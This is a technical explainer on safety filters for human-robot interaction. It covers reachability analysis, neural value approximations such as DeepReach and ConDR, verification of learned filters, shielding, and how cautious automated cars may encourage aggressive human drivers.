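The left-or-right example shows that a person may lose little by departing from the equilibrium. If the person's preference for the left is reduced from 0.3 to 0.03, the game still has exactly one Nash equilibrium, with the person near −1 and the robot near 1. An engineer could prove this because there is only a single number to search. Yet going right would raise the person's cost by only 0.06. Someone who goes right to avoid a puddle, or without thinking about it, ends up less than 0.01 from the robot.

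## What can guarantee safety when the computed equilibrium may be wrong?

An equilibrium does not limit what a person does, so engineers often use a separate controller, called a safety filter, to prevent collisions. The planner still proposes actions for the task, using whatever solution its solver found. The filter checks each action and overrides it before the robot enters a state from which avoiding a collision is no longer guaranteed. Because the filter does not use the planner's forecast, a solver that misses the equilibrium, or finds a different one from the person's, can make the robot slow but not unsafe.

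### States from which the robot cannot be sure of escaping

Let g(s) be a safety margin, such as the distance between robot and person minus the smallest distance allowed, so failure states have g(s) ≤ 0. Reachability analysis sets up a zero-sum game over the smallest margin along the trajectory, which the robot tries to maximize and the imagined person tries to minimize. The value of this game, V, is the largest minimum margin the robot can guarantee. A higher V is safer, and because V depends only on the smallest margin, a large margin at one moment cannot make up for a failure at another.

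Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, gives the version for discrete time steps and no time limit:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\; \max_u \min_w V\big(f(s,u,w)\big) \Big\}$$

A state's safety value is the smaller of its current safety margin and the best safety value the robot can guarantee for the next state.

In continuous time, f gives the rate at which the state changes, and V also depends on the time remaining, τ. The recursion becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs condition, which Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, write as

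$$\max\Big\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} - H(s,\nabla V),\;\; V - g(s) \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(s,0) = g(s)$$

$$H(s,p) = \max_u \min_w\; p^\top f(s,u,w)$$

The second term in the braces keeps V from exceeding the present margin. If V is below the present margin, the danger is still to come, and the first term must be zero. Allowing a little more time then changes V at the rate H, the best rate the robot can secure against the person's most harmful action.

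The states with V(s, τ) ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube. From any of them, the worst allowed human behaviour leads to a failure within time τ, however the robot responds. (A backward reachable set covers only failure at exactly time τ.) A robot that stays outside the tube always has a safe action.

This calculation avoids the local solutions that trap trajectory planners. It optimises only the actions at one instant, because V already accounts for everything later. If the dynamics are linear in the actions, as for a car controlled by acceleration and turning rate, the best and worst actions lie at the limits of their ranges, so there are no inferior local solutions. A grid solver uses dynamic programming, so it compares passing left with passing right without a starting guess.

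### A braking example

A robot drives at speed v along a narrow path towards a person d metres away. It can brake at up to 2 m/s² but cannot reverse. The person can walk either way along the path at up to 2 m/s, Hu's bound for pedestrians. The robot cannot prevent a person from walking into it when it is parked, so a failure here means contact while the robot is still moving.

To stop from speed v, the robot needs v/2 seconds and v²/4 metres. In that time the person can walk v metres towards it. The gap that remains in the worst case is the safety value:

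$$V(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{4} - v$$

The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs condition confirms this. The gap changes at the rate −v − w, where w is the person's speed towards the robot, and v falls at the braking rate a. So

$$H = \max_{a \le 2}\; \min_{|w| \le 2} \Big[ -v - w + a\Big(\frac{v}{2} + 1\Big) \Big] = -v - 2 + v + 2 = 0$$

with full braking and a person who approaches at full speed. Even against the worst person, then, braking keeps V from falling. If V is at least zero when the robot starts to brake, it is still at least zero when the robot stops.

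At 2 m/s, the robot needs a gap of 1 + 2 = 3 m. Suppose the filter checks every 0.1 seconds. If the robot holds its speed, it and the person could each cover 0.2 m before the next check, so the filter allows this only if the gap is at least 3.4 m. For the robot to accelerate at 1 m/s², the filter requires about 3.61 m.

Suppose the planner settles on the wrong equilibrium, in which the person steps off the path. The robot starts 6 m away, and the planner proposes driving at 2 m/s all the way. The person instead keeps walking towards the robot at 1 m/s. After 0.9 seconds the gap is 3.3 m and the filter brakes. The robot stops 1.3 m from the person. If the person had sped up to 2 m/s when braking began, the gap would have been 0.3 m, and any other motion within the bound would have left more.

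Over a five-second plan, this person could reach anywhere within 10 m, but the robot did not have to avoid that whole area, because it could react to the person. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, point out that forward methods do not account for this ability and mark everywhere the person might reach as off limits.

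### What the guarantee rests on

The 3 m rule depends on the bound on the person's speed. Hu's bound for a Segway rider is 8 m/s, which would require a gap of 9 m. If a rider approaches at that speed and the filter still assumes a pedestrian, the filter starts braking the robot at a gap of 3 m, and the robot and rider collide 0.31 seconds later with the robot still moving at about 1.4 m/s.

The rule also depends on the dynamics model. On a wet floor that halves the braking strength, the robot needs a 6 m gap. Finally, the rule depends on V. If the computed V is too high by 0.5 m, the filter lets the gap shrink to 2.5 m, and the robot is still moving at 0.45 m/s when a person approaching at full speed reaches it.

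V has a formula when there are two numbers to track. For most robots, an engineer has to compute it on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a problem that limits all dynamic programming. Givens and colleagues used 81 points per dimension, or 531,441 points, for a three-dimensional collision game between two aircraft. At the same spacing, their 13-dimensional quadrotor would need more than 10²⁴ points. Hu puts the practical limit at seven dimensions. Tian and colleagues stayed below it by using five numbers to describe two cars relative to each other and by computing a library of tubes in advance.

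### Neural networks in place of the grid

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network V_θ. Training picks random states and times and measures how badly the network violates the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs condition there:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\max\Big\{ \frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial \tau} - H(s,\nabla V_\theta),\; V_\theta - g(s) \Big\}\Big|$$

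If this loss were zero everywhere, the network would be exact. Training adjusts one network to reduce one loss, so it cannot cycle the way two players' updates can. But the loss is non-convex in the network's weights, and in practice it never reaches zero. It also penalizes errors in either direction equally. Givens and colleagues found that DeepReach's value was too high in about a third of the states in the three-dimensional aircraft game and about half of those in a six-dimensional version. Near the edge of the tube, a value that is too high can make an unsafe state look safe.

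Their own method, ConDR, pushes the errors towards caution. It builds the network's output as

$$V_\theta(s,\tau) = g(s) - \tau\,\mathrm{softplus}\big(N_\theta(s,\tau)\big)$$

where N_θ is the raw network and softplus is always positive, so V_θ can never exceed the present margin. The main loss term penalises the network whenever ∂V_θ/∂τ − H rises above −ε, for a small margin ε. An exact solution of this shifted problem would never be above the true value and at most ετ below it. A network that called every state unsafe would also satisfy the main term, so ConDR adds terms that keep the value from falling too low. When Givens and colleagues left those terms out, training did produce that useless answer. The resulting filter overrode everything and collided in 35% of runs, against 18% with no filter at all.

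They then tested the filters in chases that started from states that the grid solution had classed as safe. The percentages are collision rates.

| Chase | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three dimensions, pursuer heads straight for the aircraft | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Three dimensions, trained pursuer | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Six dimensions, pursuer heads straight for the aircraft | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
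| Six dimensions, trained pursuer | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |

An exact filter should have prevented essentially all these collisions. The six-dimensional game describes the same encounter as the three-dimensional one, but in absolute instead of relative coordinates, so most of the extra collisions probably come from the harder learning problem. In six dimensions, ConDR misclassified only 0.06% of the unsafe states at the full time horizon, yet the trained pursuer still caught the aircraft in 7.8% of runs. One likely reason is that a chase drives the aircraft towards the edge of the safe set, where small errors matter most. The filter also uses the slope of V_θ to decide which way to turn, and that slope can be wrong even where V_θ has the correct sign.

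Adversarial reinforcement learning, used in frameworks such as ISAACS, trains a safety policy for the robot against an adversary that tries to cause failures. A third network, the critic, estimates the safety value. This brings back both the two-player training problem, including its oscillations, and the one-sided error of worst-case planning. If the adversary misses a harmful behaviour, the critic's value will be too high.

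A later algorithm, MAGICS, provably converges, but only to a local minimax solution, according to *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026). Small changes to the adversary's attack therefore can't make it more harmful, but a very different attack might still do more harm. That paper used MAGICS for a contest between robots with 62-dimensional observations, far too many dimensions to solve on a grid. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023), Li, Hu and colleagues prove that their scheme converges to the optimal safety policy, but only for finite sets of states and actions. For continuous problems, they replace the exact worst case with trained adversary networks.

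### Checking a learned filter after training

Because training gives no guarantee, engineers test the finished filter. Hu describes a method that Lin and Bansal published in 2024. It draws N random starting states from the region that the network calls safe, simulates the robot from each, and counts the failures, k. If

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

then with confidence 1 − β, a new random start from that region leads to failure with probability at most p. With β = 10⁻⁵, certifying a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 11,500 runs without a single failure. One in a million takes about 11.5 million.

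The test needs no assumption about how training went, so it can certify a network that works even if training stopped at a poor local minimum. But its result is probabilistic and covers random starts, not the worst start. Hu notes that when a simulated person is involved, the result also covers only the behaviour policy used in the simulations. Hu argues that an aggressive simulated opponent makes the test demanding, and that gentler people should usually cause fewer failures. That is plausible, but the test still falls short of the safety guarantee defined at the start, which covers every behaviour in 𝒲.

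Givens and colleagues sampled the network's violations of the reachability condition instead of running whole trajectories. With 200,000 samples, they obtained a bound that holds on 99% of the sampled region with 99.9% confidence. The theorem that would turn this bound into a certificate requires the bound to hold everywhere, and they acknowledge that finite sampling cannot show this.

Formal verification can guarantee safety even if the computed equilibrium is wrong. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) encodes the network and the safety condition as an optimisation problem with integer variables. If a solver proves that no violation exists, safety is guaranteed, not just probable, for every state in the region, though the result still depends on the dynamics model and the bounds on the person. The proof is difficult because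 it again requires a global search to rule out violations anywhere in the region. Hu (2025), in *From Gambits to Assurances*, concedes that neural filters are hard to assure by design and proposes a check while the robot is running. An algorithm computes a region guaranteed to contain the robot's next movements under the untrusted network, and the robot proceeds only if that region is safe.

### Shrinking the unsafe set with a model of the person

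A filter that guards against everything a person could physically do intervenes often. Tian and colleagues let the robot guard against less when the person behaves as a game-theoretic model predicts. Their robot considers two roles for a human driver: a leader, who expects the robot to adapt, or a follower, who adapts to the robot. In either role, the probability of a plan w is proportional to

$$e^{-\beta J_H}$$

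where J_H is the driver's modelled cost and β measures how closely the driver follows the model. With a large β, low-cost plans dominate. With β near zero, all plans are about equally likely. The robot then repeats these steps:

1. Update the probabilities of each role and of three values of β from the driver's recent movements.
2. Discard future plans with a probability of 0.001 or less.
3. Find the hardest braking, acceleration and steering in the plans that remain.
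4. Load the backward reachable tube for those limits, and override the planner at its edge.

When a driver does something that is unlikely under the model, the estimate of β falls. More plans then remain after step 2, the limits widen, and the tube grows back towards its full size. The table shows the average number of time steps per run in which the safety controller took over.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full tube | Roundabout, adjusted tube | Highway, full tube | Highway, adjusted tube |
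|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

None of these runs ended in a collision, but each entry comes from only 20 runs, and zero collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. The tests with part of the method removed are more informative. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate and trusted the game model completely, the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of runs. When they kept the estimate but used a model of drivers who ignore the robot, there were no collisions, but the controller took over about as often as with the full tube.

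Because of the delay in step 1, a prediction error can still cause a collision if the tube grows only after the robot needs the extra room. In the braking example, suppose the robot predicts that the person will approach at no more than 0.5 m/s, which cuts the required gap at a robot speed of 2 m/s from 3 m to 1.5 m. At a gap of 1.6 m, the person starts walking toward the robot at 2 m/s. Even if the filter restores the full tube instantly, the robot is already well inside it. The robot brakes at once but hits the person 0.45 seconds later, while still moving at 1.1 m/s.

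Hu's work on belief-space filters includes the robot's beliefs in the state, so the analysis covers how those beliefs may change during the encounter as well as how the bodies may move. In an 18-dimensional simulation, a car must infer whether someone crossing the road is a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and which of nine destinations they are heading for. It stops guarding against any possibility whose probability falls below a threshold. Over 1,000 trials against a trained adversary, this filter kept 94.3% of runs safe and completed 99.8% of its tasks. A learned filter that ignored beliefs kept 77.7% of runs safe and completed 37.6% of its tasks. An exact worst-case filter would not fail from inside its own safe set, so the 77.7% safety rate reflects training errors, starting states where no such guarantee was possible, or both.

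The adversary learned to move in ways that kept the car's beliefs close to even, so the car took longer to recognise what it was facing. In a verification run of 20,000 trials, the car's inference failed in 475, meaning that the person did something outside the range the car was guarding against. Of those 475 trials, 338 (71%) ended unsafe, compared with about 0.5% of the others. Hu then trained a classifier to reject starting states where inference was likely to fail, which raised the certified safety level from 97.34% to 99.21%. Of the 107 remaining failures, 101 still involved wrong inference.

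*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) ties the safety margin more directly to the forecast by widening the margin when the person's next action is uncertain. Its guarantee is also a probability over the distribution of human actions. All three methods give the robot more room to move by relying on a forecast again.

### Assuming that the person will brake

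Shielding, another name for overriding an arbitrary controller, can also rest on an assumption about how people avoid accidents. In *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021) assume that a person may do anything as long as they can still keep themselves safe. When they no longer can, the person is assumed to take some action from a stated set, such as braking at a minimum rate while steering within certain limits. The paper also assumes that the person takes into account the robot's backup action, usually gradual braking.

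Before each step, the shield computes every state that could follow if the robot took the planner's action once and both parties then took their backup actions. If all those states are safe and both parties end at rest, the robot takes the planner's action. Otherwise it takes its backup action. The shield uses boxes that are certain to contain the reachable states, so it may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one, as long as the assumptions hold.

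If the person in the braking example also brakes at 2 m/s² from 2 m/s, each party needs 1 m to stop, so a gap of 2 m prevents any contact. Without that assumption, no gap is enough, because the person can always walk up to the stopped robot. A designer can also choose a backup action other than stopping. Inala and colleagues tested pulling over to the side of a highway and clearing a junction before braking.

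Inala and colleagues combined the shield with a controller that ignored people and drove straight for its goal. With simulated humans, the shielded robot was always safe and much faster than a hand-built planner that assumed the human would keep a constant speed. Then 18 people controlled the human's car from a keyboard, with instructions to put safety first but try to arrive before the robot. The shielded robot was no longer always safe, and the hand-built planner was somewhat safer. The researchers had made the shield as aggressive as possible without failing on the simulated humans, and they suggest more conservative settings tuned to real drivers. The result is consistent with their theorem, which covers only people who meet its assumptions, and suggests that real people did not always meet them.

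### Can caution teach people to take risks?

All these guarantees treat 𝒲 as fixed, but people may change their behaviour once they know what a robot will do. In *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023) argue that drivers who learn that automated cars always yield will start to cut in front of them, which raises the risk for everyone. They cite laboratory experiments in which people exploited programs that always cooperated.

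In their model, a large population of drivers meets a large population of automated cars, and each party acts either cautiously or aggressively. Drivers gradually shift towards whichever choice has the lower cost for them, but they do not take rare crashes into account. At a stop-sign junction, the model gives a driver who meets a cautious car a cost of −65.51 for caution and −96.80 for aggression. Against an aggressive car, caution costs −17.93 and aggression 69.23. If h is the share of cautious drivers and c the share of encounters in which the cars are cautious, one of the three learning rules they consider is

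$$\dot h = h(1-h)\,\big[-31.29\,c + 87.16\,(1-c)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the driver's gain from caution. Under worst-case control, c = 1, so this term is negative and h falls to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same happens with any mixture of the three rules.

Whether this makes the road more dangerous depends on the situation. The table gives the model's probability of a crash in one encounter.

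| Situation that the type represents | Both cautious | One aggressive | Both aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop-sign junction | 0.078% | 0.109% | 0.147% |
| B: narrow road with falling rocks | 0.147% | 0.134% | 0.172% |
| C: lane change | 0.058% | 0.073% | 0.150% |
| D: high-speed lane change | 0.057% | 0.044% | 0.077% |

With cautious cars, every encounter eventually has one aggressive party. Compared with mutual caution, this raises the risk by 40% in type A and 26% in type C, but lowers it in types B and D. On the narrow road, having one aggressive party quickly settles who goes first. In the high-speed lane change, slowing down to yield among fast vehicles can make a crash more likely. In a longer version of the same paper, Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2022) therefore list worst-case control as the safest choice in types B and D.

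The proposed remedy is for the cars to be aggressive just often enough to make drivers cautious. In type A, drivers gain from caution once the cars are cautious in fewer than 73.6% of encounters. All drivers then become cautious, and the calculated crash risk is about 0.086%, a fifth lower than under worst-case control. But the cars would have to deliberately ignore their safety distance in more than a quarter of encounters, which rules out the kind of guarantee that a filter provides.

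The crash risks for all four types come from simulations of one narrow road with different settings, with no human subjects, and Zhang and colleagues list the restriction to two intentions as a limitation. In their simulation, a driver who refuses to slow down forces the cautious car onto gravel, where it may crash. A filter that counted leaving the road as a failure, as Hu's does, would have to brake earlier or wait for the other car to pass. The objection is therefore strongest against filters that omit some of the dangers of yielding.

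Hu's 2025 paper takes a different approach to over-caution by keeping the worst-case filter and giving the robot a planner that anticipates it. The planner predicts which encounters would trigger an override and changes course early, so the robot needs fewer abrupt manoeuvres. The robot can also learn about the person during the encounter, which can narrow the range of behaviour the filter guards against. In the road-crossing simulation, a belief-space filter made the car much less hesitant. But a robot that gives way once it recognises an aggressive driver still rewards aggression. Hu's trained adversary learned to exploit the car's uncertainty, but neither Hu's simulations nor the keyboard trials by Inala and colleagues measured how real people change their behaviour over repeated encounters.
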